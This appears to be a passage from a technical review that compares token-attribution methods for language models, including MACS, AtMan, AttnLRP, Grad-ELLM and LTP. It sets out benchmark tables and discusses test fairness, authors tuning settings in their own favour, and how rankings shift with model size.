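Lan and colleagues compared their own method, MACS, with AtMan, AttnLRP and rollout on 350 SQuAD 2.0 questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. The first column shows how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage. The other three come from a deletion test that removed up to 20 per cent of the passage, let the model answer again and measured how much of the original wording remained (ROUGE-L, relative to the unaltered passage):

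| | Ranking of the answer | Wording kept, most important removed first | Wording kept, least important removed first | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.933 | 0.315 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.609 | 0.932 | 0.323 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.823 | 0.906 | 0.082 |
| Random scores | 0.113 | | | −0.006 |

MACS and AttnLRP are about equally good, since their confidence intervals overlap in both the ranking and the gain. AtMan is far behind them in both. Its gain is also lower than rollout's, but those two intervals overlap. Four other measures of the output, including perplexity, give the same order of methods but add little independent evidence, because they all use the same removals.

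The ranking test was unfair to AtMan. Lan and colleagues counted only each method's best generation step, but AtMan produced one set of scores for the whole response, so it had no steps to choose from. Choosing the best step seems to raise scores, judging by the random baseline. A single random ranking of 169 tokens, the average passage length, would score about 0.05 if three of them belonged to the answer. The reported random baseline was 0.113, more than twice that, probably because it is the best of several random rankings.

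The deletion test avoided this problem by using one ranking per method for each response. When a method gave scores at every step, Lan and colleagues typically averaged them. AtMan still had the lowest gain, so the choice of step can't be the main reason for its poor results.

The test removed tokens by masking them so that no position could attend to them. AtMan does something close to this when it scores a token, so the test should even have favoured AtMan.

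AtMan's top-ranked tokens were somewhat better choices than rollout's, since removing them left less of the responses' original wording (0.783 against 0.823). AtMan fell behind rollout because removing its *lowest*-ranked tokens also changed the responses considerably. It must therefore have ranked some important tokens near the bottom.

If the test kept the sign of AtMan's scores, the lowest-ranked tokens were those whose suppression made the response more likely. Removing them should then have lowered perplexity, but it rose by 2.5 per cent on average. AtMan's treatment of negative attention scores could explain this. If a useful token has negative attention scores in the heads that matter, multiplying those scores by 0.1 makes the heads attend to it more. The response then becomes more likely, and AtMan gives the token a negative score. The log-additive variant would avoid this error.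 Lan and colleagues adapted the published AtMan code to Llama, but they don't mention trying this variant or retuning the settings, so this explanation remains a guess.

They also applied MACS to 200 photographs with one marked object each, using Qwen 2.5-VL-7B, and it scored 0.602 for ranking the object above the background. They call this promising but give no comparison. A random ranking would score roughly the object's share of the image, which they don't report. In the photographs Deiseroth and colleagues took from the same collection, objects covered 56 per cent of the image, so 0.602 may be little better than chance.

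### Why AtMan's results on SQuAD 2.0 differ

AtMan located answers well on Mixtral and Flan-T5-XL but poorly on Llama 3.1 8B, although all three tests used questions from SQuAD 2.0. The tests used different measures, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the answer's tokens are unlikely to rank low when the overlap with the marked answer is 0.83.

The choice of target may matter more. On Llama, AtMan had to explain the entire response, and averaging over words such as "Normandy is located in" dilutes the effect of suppressing "France" in the passage. Lan and colleagues also told the model not to quote the original text, which may have led it to reword answers that the test required word for word.

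The two studies also selected questions differently. Achtibat and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly, while Lan and colleagues required only that the passage contain the answer. When the model answers incorrectly, a faithful attribution should point to whatever misled it, but Lan and colleagues' test counts this as an error.

Finally, the AtMan settings that Deiseroth and colleagues recommend come from work on photographs with a different model. One study searched for better settings, but the other apparently didn't. To find out which of these differences matters, someone would have to rerun AtMan on Llama 3.1 8B with tuned settings and only the answer's words as the target. Until then, the score of 0.315 is better evidence about this particular set-up than about AtMan in general. The deletion result is harder to dismiss, but it came from the same untuned settings.

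### Grad-ELLM and seven older methods

Huang and Chan (2026) tested their method, Grad-ELLM, on five datasets. Two contain film reviews, one (BoolQ) contains yes-or-no questions about passages, and two require the model to generate longer text. They compared Grad-ELLM with seven older methods, but not with AtMan or AttnLRP. One of the seven is DeepLIFT, a backpropagation method that compares each activation in the model with its value on a reference input.

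The table shows which method did best on each measure, with the score of random attributions in brackets. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the corrected versions, which remove or keep the same share of words for every method. Higher scores are better, except for insertion.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Grad-ELLM, 0.919 (0.779) | Grad-ELLM, 0.520 (0.499) | Grad-ELLM, 0.420 (0.377) |
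| Sufficiency | DeepLIFT, 0.505 (0.427) | Gradient and input times gradient, 0.467 (0.365) | Attention, 0.619 (0.510) |
| Deletion | Value Zeroing, 0.286 (0.231) | Attention, 0.302 (0.238) | not tested |
| Insertion | DeepLIFT, 0.142 (0.213) | Gradient, 0.140 (0.224) | not tested |

Grad-ELLM scored best on comprehensiveness for all three models, but its margins were small. On Mistral, it beat DeepLIFT by 0.003 and random scores by 0.021. On sufficiency, it ranked seventh of eight for both smaller models, ahead of only ReAGent. Huang and Chan suggest that Grad-ELLM covers the relevant evidence broadly but is less precise about which words matter most.

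Grad-ELLM's larger lead on Llama 3.1 8B depends on one dataset, BoolQ, where it scored 2.398. No method exceeded 0.82 on any of the other four datasets. Across those four, Value Zeroing and attention had the highest average, 0.57. Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55, about the same as DeepLIFT and input times gradient, and random attributions averaged 0.50.

The ranking also changed when the test reused the attention weights from the full prompt instead of recomputing them. For one of the two smaller models, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh on comprehensiveness, and Value Zeroing came first.

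Random scores also beat some of the older methods on comprehensiveness, both on the smaller models and on Llama 3.1 70B, where they beat DeepLIFT, input times gradient and integrated gradients. But nearly all the methods beat random scores in the ordinary deletion test on the smaller models, so the comprehensiveness measure may be part of the problem.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* introduces LTP, which scores input tokens as well as parts of the model. It starts from the target token's row of the final matrix and passes it back through the layers, holding most of the recorded activations fixed.

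The tests on Llama 3.1 8B cover factual statements, questions from SQuAD 2.0 and film reviews from IMDb. One test zeroes the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens, and another zeroes everything else. The total is the probability of the correct next token in the second test minus its probability in the first, so higher is better:

| | Facts | SQuAD 2.0 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
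| Attention, mean | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP had the best total on all three datasets, and its lead was by far the largest on film reviews. On SQuAD 2.0, averaging the attention weights did almost as well, and removing the tokens with the highest average attention lowered the probability slightly more than removing LTP's top tokens did.

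The comparison leaves out AtMan and LTP. LTP would have been the most informative competitor because it handles the softmax the same way as AttnLRP, so a direct test would have shown what the rest of LTP adds.

The plain gradient did worse than random scores here on questions about passages. Huang and Chan used the same model and found that the plain gradient had the best sufficiency of all methods on BoolQ, which also consists of questions about passages. The method moved from one end of the ranking to the other because the two studies used different questions and different ways of choosing which embeddings to zero.

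Shilpika and colleagues' comparison of their probabilistic score covers only seven prompts, enough to illustrate how the score behaves but too few to rank methods.

### How the order changes between studies

The next table lists some of the main tests, including three from earlier sections. It leaves out random scores and a few methods that appear in only one study.

| Study | Test and model | Authors' own method | Order, best first |
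|---|---|---|---|
| Deiseroth and colleagues | Share of relevance on the answer, GPT-J | AtMan | AtMan, Chefer's method, input times gradient, integrated gradients, rollout |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Top token in the answer, Mixtral 8x7B | AttnLRP | AttnLRP, Chefer's method, AtMan, integrated gradients, input times gradient, CP-LRP, rollout |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Deletion on film reviews, Llama 2 7B | AttnLRP | AttnLRP, CP-LRP, Chefer's method, integrated gradients, input times gradient, AtMan, rollout |
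| Lan and colleagues | Ranking of the answer, Llama 3.1 8B | MACS | MACS, AttnLRP, AtMan, rollout |
| Lan and colleagues | Deletion on the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B | MACS | AttnLRP, MACS, rollout, AtMan |
| Huang and Chan | Comprehensiveness, Llama 3.1 8B | Grad-ELLM | Grad-ELLM, DeepLIFT, gradient and input times gradient, integrated gradients, attention, Value Zeroing, ReAGent |
| Huang and Chan | Sufficiency, Llama 3.1 8B | Grad-ELLM | DeepLIFT, input times gradient and integrated gradients, gradient, Value Zeroing, attention, Grad-ELLM, ReAGent |
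| *Layer-wise Target Propagation* | Zeroing on SQuAD 2.0, Llama 3.1 8B | LTP | LTP, mean attention, integrated gradients, input times gradient, rollout, gradient |
| You and colleagues | Deletion on film reviews, BERT | none | CP-LRP, AttnLRP, leave-one-out |
| Arras and colleagues | Subject of the verb, Llama 3.2 1B | none | AttnLRP, CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit, input times gradient, gradient |

Rollout ranks most consistently, at or near the bottom of every comparison that includes it. AttnLRP is first or second in every test that includes it, except that Arras and colleagues found it behind ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP on GPT-2. AtMan ranges from first to last. It does better on tests that involve locating an answer in a passage than on tests that remove tokens, both within the AttnLRP experiments and within those on MACS.

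Chefer's method and AtMan swap ranks between the first two rows. The margin in the first row was one percentage point, and the test in the second counts only the top token. AtMan would still be ahead on Mixtral if the methods were scored by overlap with the answer. The rankings therefore differ mostly because the tests define a good attribution differently.

### Authors testing their own methods

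In eight of the comparisons, researchers tested their own method against others, and it came first in six. Some of these wins may reflect real improvement, because researchers usually design a method to fix a known fault in older ones. A method that lost its own tests would also be hard to publish, so methods that lost are mostly missing from the record.

But authors also make many choices that can favour their method without any intention to mislead, most visibly in tuning. Huang and Chan tried five options for how many layers Grad-ELLM should combine. For each dataset and model, they picked the option that did best on the same measures they reported. They ran the competing methods at default or reduced settings. Grad-ELLM's final lead on Mistral was 0.003, and choosing the best of five options could easily account for a difference that small.

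The AttnLRP experiments show how large such an effect can be. For image models, Achtibat and colleagues added a rule that reduces noise in the relevance scores. When they applied the same rule to CP-LRP, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, compared with 6.19 for AttnLRP. Had they used the rule only in AttnLRP, their method would have scored more than twice as high as CP-LRP, and nearly all of the difference would have come from the rule.

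Authors also choose the tests for their own methods. Huang and Chan evaluated Grad-ELLM mainly with measures they had designed, and they acknowledge that Grad-ELLM suits these better than tests that depend on the order of a few top tokens. Their criticism of the older measures is sound, and they also report the deletion and insertion tests that Grad-ELLM didn't win. Still, the comprehensiveness scores alone give too favourable an impression of the method. The best-step rule in the MACS experiments had a similar effect on AtMan, although it helped AttnLRP and rollout as well as MACS.

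A method's good results are more convincing when they come from a rival's paper, because a rival has no reason to favour it. Lan and colleagues wanted to show that MACS was better than AttnLRP, but AttnLRP matched it, and this is among the best evidence in AttnLRP's favour. AtMan's best results outside its own paper are the overlap scores on Mixtral and Flan-T5-XL. Its bad results also come from rivals, so they deserve more caution than its good ones, particularly where nobody tuned its settings.

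### Comparisons by people without a method of their own

You et al. and Arras et al. compared existing methods and had no new one to promote. Neither study tested AtMan. You et al. tested only BERT, so their results may not apply to models that generate text.

The comparison by Arras and colleagues isn't entirely independent either. The AttnLRP paper's acknowledgements include Leila Arras, for "invaluable feedback", and Johanna Vielhaben, who co-developed symmetric relevance gain, for improving the paper's faithfulness measure. These ties don't make the results wrong. Arras and colleagues reported plainly that AttnLRP lost on GPT-2, which researchers with a strong interest in the method might have played down.

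In both studies, the best form of LRP depends on the model and the task. In the AttnLRP paper, by contrast, AttnLRP wins every deletion test.

### The age and size of the models

Most of these results come from small and fairly old models. Deiseroth and colleagues used GPT-J, from 2021, for their test on passages, and BERT and GPT-2 are older. Llama 2 and Mixtral date from 2023, and Llama 3.1 8B, which three of the studies share, dates from July 2024. Mixtral, the largest language model in the tests of AtMan against AttnLRP, has about 47 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token. Neither of these studies tested AtMan on a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers.

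A method's ranking on one model may not carry over to a larger one. Huang and Chan tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the same five datasets. On the 8B model, attention came sixth on sufficiency and did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness. On the 70B model, it came first on sufficiency and second on comprehensiveness, with 0.416 against Grad-ELLM's 0.420.
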